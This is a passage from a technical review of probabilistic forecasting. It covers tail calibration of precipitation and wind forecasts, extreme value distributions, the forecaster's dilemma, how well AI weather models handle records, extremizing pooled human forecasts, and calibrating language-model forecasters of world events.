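where the sum runs over all forecasts, including those for dry days. If the forecast probabilities of more than 15 mm add up to 200 and rain exceeds 15 mm 400 times, the ratio is 2 and the forecasts gave heavy rain half the probability they should have. A ratio below 1 means they gave it too much.

To check the second factor, Allen and colleagues take only the cases that exceeded the threshold and compute

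z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast gave a 4% chance of more than 10 mm and a 1% chance of more than 20 mm, and 20 mm fell. Then z = (0.99 − 0.96) / 0.04 = 0.75. According to the forecast, if rain exceeded 10 mm, there was a 75% chance that it would stay below 20 mm. The severity ratio is the share of z values, over many such cases, that are at most u. It should equal u for every u between 0 and 1, so a quarter of the values should be at most 0.25. If the values cluster near 1, rain above the threshold tends to be heavier than forecast, which means the forecast tail is too light.

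A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity ratio approaches u as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. In practice, one checks several high thresholds and stops where the data run out.

Either ratio can be right when the forecasts are wrong. If a forecaster gives every amount above t half its true probability, the severity ratio is still right, because halving F's upper tail doesn't change its shape. Shuffling good forecasts among days leaves the average probability the same, so the occurrence ratio is still right, but the heaviest rain then usually falls on days with mild forecasts, and the z values cluster near 1.

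Ordinary calibration checks can miss such errors. They test whether F(y), the forecast probability of rainfall at or below the observed amount, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over all days, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out and still distort the tail. Neither ordinary calibration nor tail calibration makes a forecast informative, because a forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day passes both tests.

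### Extreme value distributions

How can anyone choose the shape of a tail from a handful of heavy rainfalls? Extreme value theory offers an answer under fairly general conditions. In the peaks-over-threshold method, one picks a high threshold t and models only the amounts by which observations exceed it. For most common distributions, these excesses come to follow the generalized Pareto distribution as t rises:

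P(Y > t + x | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls. When ξ is positive, the probability falls like a power of x. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential decline. When ξ is negative, the excess has a largest possible value.

Suppose rain exceeds 10 mm on 1% of days, with σ = 5 mm. The table compares an exponential tail with a power-law tail whose shape parameter is 0.2.

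| Rain above | Exponential tail (ξ = 0) | Power-law tail (ξ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 1 day in 272 | 1 day in 249 |
| 30 mm | 1 day in 5,460 | 1 day in 1,890 |
| 60 mm | 1 day in 2.2 million | 1 day in 24,300 |

The two are hard to tell apart at 15 mm, even with thousands of observations, but they differ by a factor of about 90 at 60 mm.

The logistic distribution, a common choice for correcting rain forecasts, has an exponential tail. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which describes the maximum of many observations, can give large amounts of rain much more probability than the logistic does, because it has a shape parameter. It shares this parameter with the generalized Pareto distribution, which comes from the same theory.

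### The test on 112 stations

Allen and colleagues compared these choices using 81,548 pairs of one-day forecasts and measurements from 112 stations across central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They tested the raw ensemble, a smoothed version of it and two EMOS corrections, one logistic and one GEV. They fitted both corrections by minimising the CRPS on 20 years of reforecasts. The thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm are roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements, so the test probably included about 2,400, 800 and 400 exceedances.

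The raw ensemble was too narrow and too wet overall, and its tail calibration got worse as the threshold rose. Smoothing it improved tail calibration but worsened overall calibration. Both EMOS corrections, logistic and GEV, made the forecasts much more reliable overall. The GEV forecasts were close to calibrated both overall and in the tail. The logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because their tail was too light, but their CRPS was roughly 1% better, so choosing by that score would have selected them.

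Allen and colleagues also tested the occurrence ratio with a binomial test and severity with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for uneven z values. At 10 and 15 mm, every method had p-values of practically zero on both tests except the GEV correction, which had mixed results.

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
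| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The tests treat all pairs as independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day. The effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs, so the low p-values overstate the evidence against the GEV correction. But the 0.83 is weak evidence in its favour, since it rests on only about 400 exceedances. The occurrence result is a little worrying because it gets worse at higher thresholds, even though fewer cases should make an error harder to detect. The GEV correction was clearly much better than the logistic one up to 15 mm, but these data cannot show whether it would be right at 60 mm.

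### Why no proper score can guarantee the tail

Switching from the CRPS to another proper score would not fix the weakness that let the logistic correction score better. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that every proper score has this weakness, as long as its expected values are finite. S(A, B) denotes the expected score of stating distribution A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores being better.

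1. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster states the mixture M = λF + (1 − λ)G, with a small λ.
2. If outcomes followed M, stating M would be at least as good as stating G, because the score is proper. So S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).
3. An expected score under M is the weighted average of the expected scores under F and G. The inequality therefore becomes λS(M, F) + (1 − λ)S(M, G) ≤ λS(G, F) + (1 − λ)S(G, G).
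4. Because the score is proper, S(F, F) ≤ S(M, F). Putting S(F, F) in place of S(M, F) and rearranging gives S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ / (1 − λ)] · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].
5. The last bracket does not depend on λ, so the penalty for stating M instead of the truth shrinks to zero as λ does.
6. The tail stays wrong for every positive λ. The probability of more than x under M, divided by that under G, is (1 − λ) + λ · (the same ratio for F and G), which grows without limit as x rises.

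For example, suppose daily rain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm, and a forecast mixes 99.9% of that distribution with 0.1% of an exponential with a mean of 10 mm. The expected CRPS is 2.5 mm for the true distribution and less than a millionth of a millimetre higher for the forecast. But the forecast overstates the probability of more than 100 mm of rain by a factor of 23. Its tail is too heavy, whereas the logistic tail was too light, but the CRPS is equally insensitive to small errors in either direction.

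The theorem also covers scores that give extra weight to large outcomes, and Allen and colleagues show that combining several scores does not solve the problem. Scores are still useful for heavy rain, because with enough data the Brier score at 15 mm will detect a wrong probability of exceeding 15 mm. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need a high quantile rather than the limiting shape of the tail, and scores can assess a quantile.

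### The forecaster's dilemma

Ordinary days dominate the average score, but judging forecasts only on the days when heavy rain fell rewards predicting heavy rain too often. A forecaster who predicts it every day would score very well, because the score excludes the days with false alarms.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) used a simulation to show that a worse forecaster can score better when only extreme outcomes are counted. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The best forecaster knows the predictable part and gives it as the forecast. An "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that number. Over all cases, the best forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the best forecaster's error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

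Large outcomes usually combine a high predictable part with a lot of upward noise. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so the best forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by 1.17. The best forecaster is not at fault, because no one could have predicted the noise. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, since large outcomes then follow large forecasts.

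Forecasters still have an incentive to exaggerate when they state a full probability distribution. Lerch and colleagues show that if forecasts are scored only when the outcome exceeds a threshold, the best strategy is to give zero probability to everything below it, which means predicting disaster with certainty every day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a shop that reviews its sales forecasts only when the strawberries sell out by midday.

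Threshold-weighted scores avoid this problem. The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates only over amounts above t but includes every day, so a false alarm still worsens the score. In the simulation, the best forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. A forecaster who ignored the predictable part and always stated the long-run distribution scored 0.019, so real information about extremes improved the score very little, even though the extremist was easy to identify.

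The severity ratio also uses only cases above the threshold, which is another reason to pair it with the occurrence ratio. The extremist's false alarms would push the occurrence ratio far below 1.

### Training for a reliable tail

Instead of checking the tail after fitting, one can include it in the training objective. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, did this for wind speeds at 124 British stations, three days ahead. They minimised

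average CRPS + γ · (tail miscalibration),

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. To measure tail miscalibration, they multiply the occurrence ratio by each quantile of the z values and take the average distance from the value that quantile should have. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile. As an alternative, they added the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of the penalty.

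They tested three corrections: EMOS, a neural network that outputs the location and scale of the distribution that EMOS uses, and a generative network that produces sample wind speeds without assuming a distribution. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. The table shows the change at γ = 5 compared with training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers are improvements. The network rows compare averages over 100 training runs.

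| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

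The 187% is so large because EMOS started with little overall miscalibration. It had a lot in the tail, so the improvement there was larger in absolute terms than the loss elsewhere. Still, the weighted CRPS achieved most of that improvement with much less of that loss, and for the neural network it worked far better than the penalty. The forecaster's dilemma also arose in training. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only uneven z values and ignored the occurrence ratio, those values became more even but every other measure got much worse.

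The trade-off exists because the models cannot represent the true distribution, which would minimise both terms at once. Choosing a better family can therefore worsen the CRPS less than forcing a poor one to fit the tail, as with the GEV correction for rain, which worsened it by about 1%. But flexibility alone was not enough, since all 100 generative networks trained only on the CRPS were miscalibrated for strong winds, even though they assumed no particular shape.

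The 100 ordinary neural networks differed only in the randomness of training. Their CRPS and overall calibration were nearly identical, but some were fairly reliable in the tails and others were badly miscalibrated there, so selecting a network by its average score would leave its tail calibration largely to chance. Both added terms greatly reduced the variation in tail calibration.

### Model upgrades and a changing climate

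When a forecast model is upgraded, a correction fitted to the old version can introduce error. Suppose the old version forecasts 2 mm too little on wet days, so the correction adds 2 mm. If the new version lacks that bias, the old correction makes its forecasts 2 mm too wet. This is conditional shift, because the relation between forecast and outcome has changed. A forecasting service can use reforecasts from the new version to refit the correction before it has collected any new outcomes.

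A warmer climate mainly changes which weather occurs. Each ensemble starts from current conditions, so its runs already reflect much of the change, and a correction can still work as long as the model's errors stay the same. But more cases will lie beyond the range of the data used to fit the correction. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) cites findings that heat records over land are now broken several times as often as they would be in a stable climate, and that rainfall records are also becoming more frequent.

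Biegert and colleagues fitted a form of isotonic regression on data from 2018 and 2019, then used it to turn single forecasts for 2020 into probability distributions. The results were less accurate than those from a correction fitted on 2020 itself, and the gap generally widened at more extreme thresholds, especially for forecasts a few days ahead or less. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap. The correction also gives no probability to any value above the highest one in its fitting data, so it cannot predict a record.

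The closest test with a longer gap between fitting and testing is of heat rather than rain. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) fitted EMOS with a normal distribution to ECMWF forecasts from 2018 and 2019, then applied it to land areas worldwide in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

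For forecasts three days ahead, the raw ensemble had an occurrence ratio of 1.48 for records, so its probabilities added up to only about two-thirds of the records that occurred. The old correction overshot, with a ratio of 0.72, so it predicted about 39% more records than occurred. For milder heat, above the 90th percentile, the ratios were 1.14 and 0.89, so both errors grew as the heat became more extreme. Even so, the correction improved the Brier score for records by 14%, and the share of records above every ensemble member fell from 39–45% to 9–16%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

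Wessel and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution has too heavy a tail for record temperatures, the opposite of the logistic distribution's problem with rain. They did not compare the old correction with one fitted to the 2022 version of the model, so their test does not separate the effect of choosing the normal distribution from the effects of model upgrades or warming.

### AI models at record values

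AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, so they may fail at values outside their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's high-resolution physical model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models that output a single value. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

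Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this result does not show a failure to extrapolate. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. That average will be too low on days selected because they set a record, as were the best forecaster's numbers in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. Biegert and colleagues used the same method to convert each model's single forecasts into distributions and scored the forecasts for every day. The AI model GraphCast then beat the physical model on every kind of record they tested, including 24-hour rainfall. But they fitted the conversions to the same data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, not how reliable a service's warnings would have been.

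AI ensembles can be checked without any conversion. In the 2022 heat test, the AI ensembles WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had occurrence ratios for records of about 0.97 and 0.94 to 0.96, respectively, much closer to 1 than the physical ensemble's ratio with or without correction. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four AI ensembles beat the physical one on heat and cold records at almost every margin and forecast range, but that their advantage in wind shrank at larger margins and longer ranges.

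The results of these comparisons depend on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 record values and the other about 796,000, but they shared only 317,000. The AI ensembles clearly did better when checked against one reconstruction, but results were mixed with the other. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though 50–52% of the record values at those stations were still higher than any ensemble member had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

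The question remains open for rain because a single year may contain too few comparable extreme cases to check the tail of an AI ensemble, whereas temperature varies smoothly in space and time, which gives researchers large samples of extremes.

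## Pooled human forecasts pushed towards 0 and 1

In forecasting tournaments, volunteers estimate the probability of an event, such as a prime minister leaving office by the end of the year, and organisers combine hundreds of these estimates into one forecast. The obvious method is to average them, but the average of several calibrated forecasts is too cautious. Organisers therefore often extremize the average, which means moving it further from a reference point, usually 50%. For a rare event, the choice of reference point can determine whether the forecast goes up or down.

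### Why the average is too cautious

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two forecasters each receive one clue. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A forecaster states 80% if their clue points to the event and 20% if it points the other way, so both forecasters are calibrated. Over 1,000 such questions, we would expect these results.

| Forecasts | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happen |
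|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 340 | 80% | 320 (94%) |
| One 80%, one 20% | 320 | 50% | 160 (50%) |
| Both 20% | 340 | 20% | 20 (6%) |

Each clue in favour multiplies the odds by four, so two of them take the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, or 94%. The average stays at 80% because averaging doesn't add the second clue's evidence to the first's.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts has this fault if the forecasts sometimes differ. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the result to quantities such as economic growth. A short argument shows why for two forecasts X₁ and X₂ with average M and outcome Y, where E is the mean over all cases.

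1. Among the cases where X₁ takes some value x, the outcome averages x, because X₁ is calibrated. Hence E[Y·X₁] = E[X₁²], and the same holds for X₂.
2. Averaging the two equations gives E[Y·M] = (E[X₁²] + E[X₂²]) / 2.
3. If M were calibrated too, E[Y·M] would equal E[M²].
4. But (X₁² + X₂²)/2 − M² = (X₁ − X₂)²/4, which is positive whenever the forecasts differ. So M cannot be calibrated.
5. The outcome and all the forecasts have the same mean, the base rate. Step 4 therefore makes the covariance of Y and M larger than the variance of M, and a straight line fitted to the outcomes against M has a slope above 1.

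In the example, the slope is 1.47, and 50% + 1.47 × 30% gives the right answer of 94%. The line pivots on the base rate, which is 50% here but can differ in other cases.

The median has the same problem as the mean. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) cites a later proof that covers every method whose result always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

### Pooling on the log-odds scale

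When the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, Bayes' theorem supplies the exact answer. With k forecasts p₁ to pₖ and a shared prior π,

log-odds(q) = log-odds(π) + Σᵢ [log-odds(pᵢ) − log-odds(π)].

Each bracket contains what one forecaster's evidence adds to the prior. Two forecasts of 80% combine to 94% if the prior is 50%, 99.3% if it is 10%, and 64% if it is 90%. In the last case both forecasters have evidence against the event, which their average of 80% does not show.

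The usual extremizing formula has no prior and a single fitted number:

log-odds(q) = a · log-odds(p), with a above 1.

Here p is the pooled forecast. The formula is temperature scaling with T = 1/a, but a > 1 moves probabilities towards 0 and 1, whereas the correction for an overconfident classifier moves them towards 50%. If k forecasters have independent evidence and a 50% prior, multiplying their average log-odds by a = k reproduces the Bayesian answer. With a hundred forecasts of 60%, this gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, which is far too extreme for a real crowd, whose members have mostly read the same news. The value of a therefore has to come from data or from an assumption about how much evidence the forecasters share.

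### Two reasons for caution

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that averaged forecasts are too close to 0.5 because of noise and missing information.

Noise in individual forecasts pulls their average towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the best available forecast is 99%, and half the forecasters are two units too high in log-odds while the other half are two units too low. They state 99.9% and 93.1%, which average 96.5%. The same noise around 1% produces an average of 3.5%. Averaging the log-odds removes the distortion, and so does taking the median of a large group, provided errors in both directions are equally likely.

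Missing information affects the median as well. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may move their forecast towards 50% because evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This is sensible for one person, but other members of the group have some of the missing evidence, so the group's forecast should be more confident than its typical member's. If everyone multiplies their log-odds by a factor c below 1, an exponent of 1/c restores them. The best exponent for the median thus indicates how much people shrink their forecasts, and the extra stretching that the mean needs indicates how noisy those forecasts are.

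Baron and colleagues tested this on the first year of a tournament on international politics, which had 1,973 forecasters and 102 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. They used 80 resolved questions with two possible answers and split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise.

| Self-rated expertise | Pooled by | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
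|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

All four exponents are well above 1, and they follow the predicted pattern: they are larger for the mean than for the median, and larger for the less expert group than for the experts. The less expert group scored worse than the experts before the correction but better after it. Perhaps its members drew on more varied evidence, which improves the pooled forecast more when the pooling method accounts for it.

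The gains of 9% to 29% would probably be smaller on new questions, because Baron and colleagues chose each exponent to minimise the Brier score on the same questions they used to measure the gains. They also left out one question that was a near miss and another that seemed misleading and had an average forecast on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, so including the second question would have lowered the exponents.

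The exponents are also less certain than they look. Baron and colleagues report errors of 0.03 to 0.09, but these are standard deviations across estimates that each leave out one question. Those estimates barely differ because they share nearly all their data. The standard formula for converting these standard deviations into sampling errors multiplies them by about nine here, which makes the first exponent 2.43 ± 0.5 and the third 3.08 ± 0.8.

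Another method is to average the log-odds first and then multiply the average by a constant. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives such a method from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, it outperformed several widely used pooling methods. Baron and colleagues also found log-odds averaging slightly better in their own data, but warned that the result might depend on how precise people are when they give extreme forecasts. For example, if nine people say 5% and one says 0%, the average log-odds correspond to 1.7% when the organisers enter the zero as one in a million, but 4.3% when they enter it as 1%, and the multiplication then magnifies this difference.

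### Where the square root of three comes from

A fitted exponent requires resolved questions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived a factor that needs none. In their setting, k experts estimate a quantity such as next year's economic growth, and whoever combines the estimates knows the prior mean μ, perhaps the historical average. The pooled estimate is

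μ + d · (average estimate − μ).

The best d depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. It is 1 if they all know the same things, because the average is then already right, and k if each holds an independent piece of a sum. Neyman and Roughgarden assume the overlap is unknown and look for the d with the best guarantee. They score a pooled estimate by how much it reduces squared error compared with stating μ, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' information could achieve.

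No guarantee is possible without some restriction. If two experts each see one random bit, and the quantity they are forecasting is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, each expert can only say 0.5, although the two bits together determine the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes, a form of diminishing returns. Under this condition, when two groups of experts both learn what one more expert knows, it never becomes harder for the first group to predict the second group's estimate.

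Under this condition, experts who still have much to learn from one another must also disagree to some extent, and averaging exploits disagreement. The proof puts a lower bound on the disagreement, with an adjustable number u. For a large number of experts the guaranteed share becomes

(1/k) · [2d − d²/(4u)], provided that u + 1/(4u) ≤ 2/d.

1. For a given d, a larger u improves the guarantee, so one raises u until the condition holds with equality. That makes d = 8u / (4u² + 1).
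2. Substituting this d turns the bracket into 64u³ / (4u² + 1)².
3. The expression peaks where 4u² = 3, so u = √3/2 and d = √3, or about 1.73.

The guarantee is then about 2.6/k, compared with 1.87/k for the plain average. The best factor is smaller with fewer experts (1.29 for two and 1.62 for ten). For two experts, the guarantee rises from 71% to 76%, and no other pooling method can have a higher guarantee under the same condition.

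The square root of three is therefore a hedge against unknown overlap, not an estimate of the overlap in any actual crowd. The theorem behind it covers a plain average of real-valued estimates, scored by squared error, with a known prior. Neyman and Roughgarden state that extremizing probabilities is not their setting. Others have multiplied log-odds by the same factor, including the log-odds of AI forecasts, but they do so by analogy, and the theorem does not imply it. The two scales can give very different results. If the prior is 0.1% and the pooled forecast is 2%, multiplying the distance between them by √3 gives a forecast of 3.4% on the ordinary scale and 16% on the log-odds scale.

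### The reference point

The usual formula stretches log-odds away from zero, and hence probabilities away from 50%. With any other reference point r, it becomes

log-odds(q) = log-odds(r) + a · [log-odds(p) − log-odds(r)].

This amounts to Platt scaling with an intercept that depends on r. The table applies a factor of √3 to a pooled forecast of 2%.

| Reference point | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
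| 50% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.59% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 16% |

The first and last results differ by a factor of about 130, even though the crowd and the exponent are the same. With a reference point of 50%, a 2% forecast counts as strong evidence against the event. But if the base rate is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 2% has evidence that makes the event about twenty times as likely as usual. If two forecasters each reached 2% from independent evidence, the exact formula with that base rate would give 29%.

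Satopää and Ungar give a less extreme example. It rains on 20% of days in a region, and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The usual rule moves this forecast towards 0, the nearer end of the scale, when it should go up. With a factor of √3, stretching from 50% turns 30% into 19%, which is below the usual 20% chance of rain, while stretching from 20% turns it into 39%.

Baron and colleagues had a reason to use 50%, since some tournament questions asked which of two parties would win an election, and neither answer counts as the event "happening". Questions about a list of possible disasters are different, because each disaster either happens or doesn't.

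For rare events, their two reasons for extremizing can require opposite corrections. Noise pulls the mean towards 50%, so a true probability of 1% may appear as a mean of 3.5%, which the correction should lower. Unshared evidence leaves the mean too close to the base rate, so the correction should raise the mean if it is above that rate. A single exponent applied to the mean cannot do both. It would be better to remove most of the noise first, by taking the median or averaging the log-odds, and then move the result away from the base rate.

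One still has to choose the base rate. In principle it is the probability that the forecasters would have stated before seeing any evidence specific to the case. For a coup in a particular country this year, one could count coups worldwide, in the region, or in that country since independence, and get very different rates. With a factor of √3, lowering the base rate tenfold raises the odds of the final forecast about 5.4-fold, because people who started from a lower rate and still arrived at 2% must have had stronger evidence.

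### When to do the opposite

How much to extremize depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) illustrate this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with a bag that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees the flip should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both landing heads, it should be 4/5. Each forecaster reports 2/3 either way, so no formula that uses only their forecasts can be right in both cases.

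Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, distinguish between the prior that everyone knows, each expert's private information, and information that the experts share but the person pooling their forecasts lacks. They measure extremizing from the prior, so in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast is more extreme than a 30% one.

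A small version of their model uses loans. Before seeing any data, everyone treats all default rates as equally likely, so the prior probability that the next loan defaults is 50%. Someone who has seen n loans, of which s defaulted, should then put that probability at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If two experts each see two loans and every loan defaults, each expert states 75%.

- If they saw four different loans, the pooled forecast should be 5/6, or 83%.
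- If one of the loans was the same, they saw three in all, and it should be 4/5, or 80%.
- If they saw the same two loans, it should stay at 75%.

Now suppose both experts saw one of the same loans, which defaulted, and the second expert's other loan was repaid. The experts state 75% and 50%, for an average of 62.5%. Together they saw two defaults in three loans, so the right forecast is 60%. The average counts the shared default twice, so the pooled forecast should move back towards the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing.

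In this model, experts with equal amounts of purely private information always call for extremizing. Shared information reduces the amount and can reverse it. In a related model based on the normal distribution, the average sometimes needs anti-extremizing even when the experts share nothing. The more flexible model that Lichtendahl and colleagues recommend for practice transforms the forecasts to another scale, where k similar experts get a combined weight of

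k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

and the prior gets 1 minus that weight. Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' information. For ten experts the combined weight is 10 if ρ is zero, 1.8 if it is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 0.9. Further scale adjustments mean that the weight isn't exactly an extremizing factor, but it shows how quickly the case for stretching weakens as information overlaps.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested that model on 1,056,724 mortgages, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The forecasts came from three machine-learning models, not from people. The best fit extremized the average in about 80% of cases and moved it the other way in the rest. Compared with a plain average, it cut log loss by 0.9% for the mortgages and 1.4% for the cars. Compared with weighted log-odds pooling that ignored the base rate, it cut log loss by only about 0.1%.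 These gains are slightly overstated, because the researchers chose one parameter by its score on the test cases. Another established extremizing method did worse than the plain average on the mortgages. The three models were trained on the same records and so shared most of their information, which left little for any of these methods to gain.

The clearest human example of shared information is a team whose members talk to each other. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters, the best performers in such tournaments, because they are good at sharing what they know. Extremizing should also do little on a website that displays the current crowd forecast, because each newcomer can start from everyone else's evidence. Baron and colleagues mention later data in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because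 the individual forecasts were much too extreme.

### Using an exponent on another crowd

Baron and colleagues doubt that one exponent suits every question. Experts' forecasts need less pushing towards 0 and 1 than other people's, and so do forecasts on questions whose outcome nobody could know, because forecasters who have all the obtainable evidence have no reason to moderate their forecasts. An exponent fitted on one crowd may therefore be wrong for the next, and the error grows towards the ends of the scale. The exponents for the mean in the two groups were 3.08 and 2.43. They turn a pooled forecast of 60% into 78% and 73%, and a pooled forecast of 5% into 0.012% and 0.078%, a nearly sevenfold difference.

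The Brier score is not very sensitive to such errors. Suppose events with a pooled forecast of 5% happen 2% of the time. An exponent of 2.43 turns the 5% into 0.078%. The extremized forecast has the lower expected Brier score, because it is 1.9 points from the true frequency and the original is 3 points away. But the original has the lower expected log loss, exceeding the minimum by 0.012, compared with 0.046 for the extremized forecast. Fitting the exponent by Brier score, as Baron and colleagues did, may therefore make forecasts of rare events worse for users who care about the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,300.

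### How good are people at 5% and below?

The tournament data provide little evidence on this question. The 1,973 forecasters attempted an average of 47 questions each, or about 93,000 forecaster-question pairs, but the exponents are based on 80 resolved questions. Adding forecasters makes the pooled forecast steadier but doesn't add outcomes. Baron and colleagues report average scores over all 80 questions, with no separate figures for low forecasts.

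Even a favourable split of the 80 questions would provide very little evidence. If 16 of them had a pooled forecast of 5% and the forecasts were exactly right, there would be a 44% chance that none of the events happened. That result would fit perfect calibration and gross underconfidence about equally well. If all 80 questions had a pooled forecast of 5% and none of the events happened, the 95% upper bound on their true rate would be 3.7%, nearly fifty times the 0.078% that an exponent of 2.43 produces. The 69 events in the other tournament study would not support a firmer conclusion.

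The evidence that extremizing helps comes from average scores, which depend mostly on less extreme forecasts, so the exponent applied to a pooled forecast of 2% is an extrapolation. It would take about 2,500 resolved questions with that forecast, and no events among them, to show that such events happen at most 0.12% of the time.

Choosing between the reference points takes far fewer questions, because they are so far apart. Among 30 independent questions with a pooled forecast of 2%, about five events should happen if the right figure is 16%, and almost certainly none if it is 0.12%. Eighteen questions without an event would be enough to reject 16% at the usual 5% level, and about 150 would be enough to reject 2%. An organiser who has kept old forecasts of unlikely events can therefore learn whether to move them up or down long before learning by how much.

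## AI forecasters of world events

Language models now answer questions that forecasting tournaments used to ask only people, such as whether a bill will pass by June. An AI forecaster searches the news, reasons about what it finds and states a probability. Some developers also adopted the tournaments' correction, multiplying the log-odds of these forecasts by the square root of three. The correction worked for one system in 2025 but failed for another in 2026.

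Stretching log-odds helps only when forecasts are too cautious, but early AI forecasters from 2023 were often overconfident and often did about as well as random guessing, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025). Lu tested newer models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

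### A fixed slope that helped

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater's AI laboratory built on o3. Ten copies of the model research each question independently. A supervising language model then looks for disagreements between them, runs further searches, and replaces their average forecast with its own if it is highly confident in the change. The last step is Platt scaling without an intercept, which multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3 (about 1.73).

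They added this step because the models hedged, giving probabilities too close to 50%. They suspect that post-training causes this, and changing the prompt helped little. In one of their examples, o3 forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for 50 metres freestyle a month later. Its reasoning cited the record's 14-year survival, which implies a risk of about 0.13% a week that the record would be broken, but it lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Another example is less convincing evidence of hedging. o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it did rise, but such indices had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% may have been a good forecast.

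The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that has questions from prediction markets and about published data such as share prices. The average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 without correction.

| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaged log-odds, multiplied | 0.1085 | – | – |
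| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
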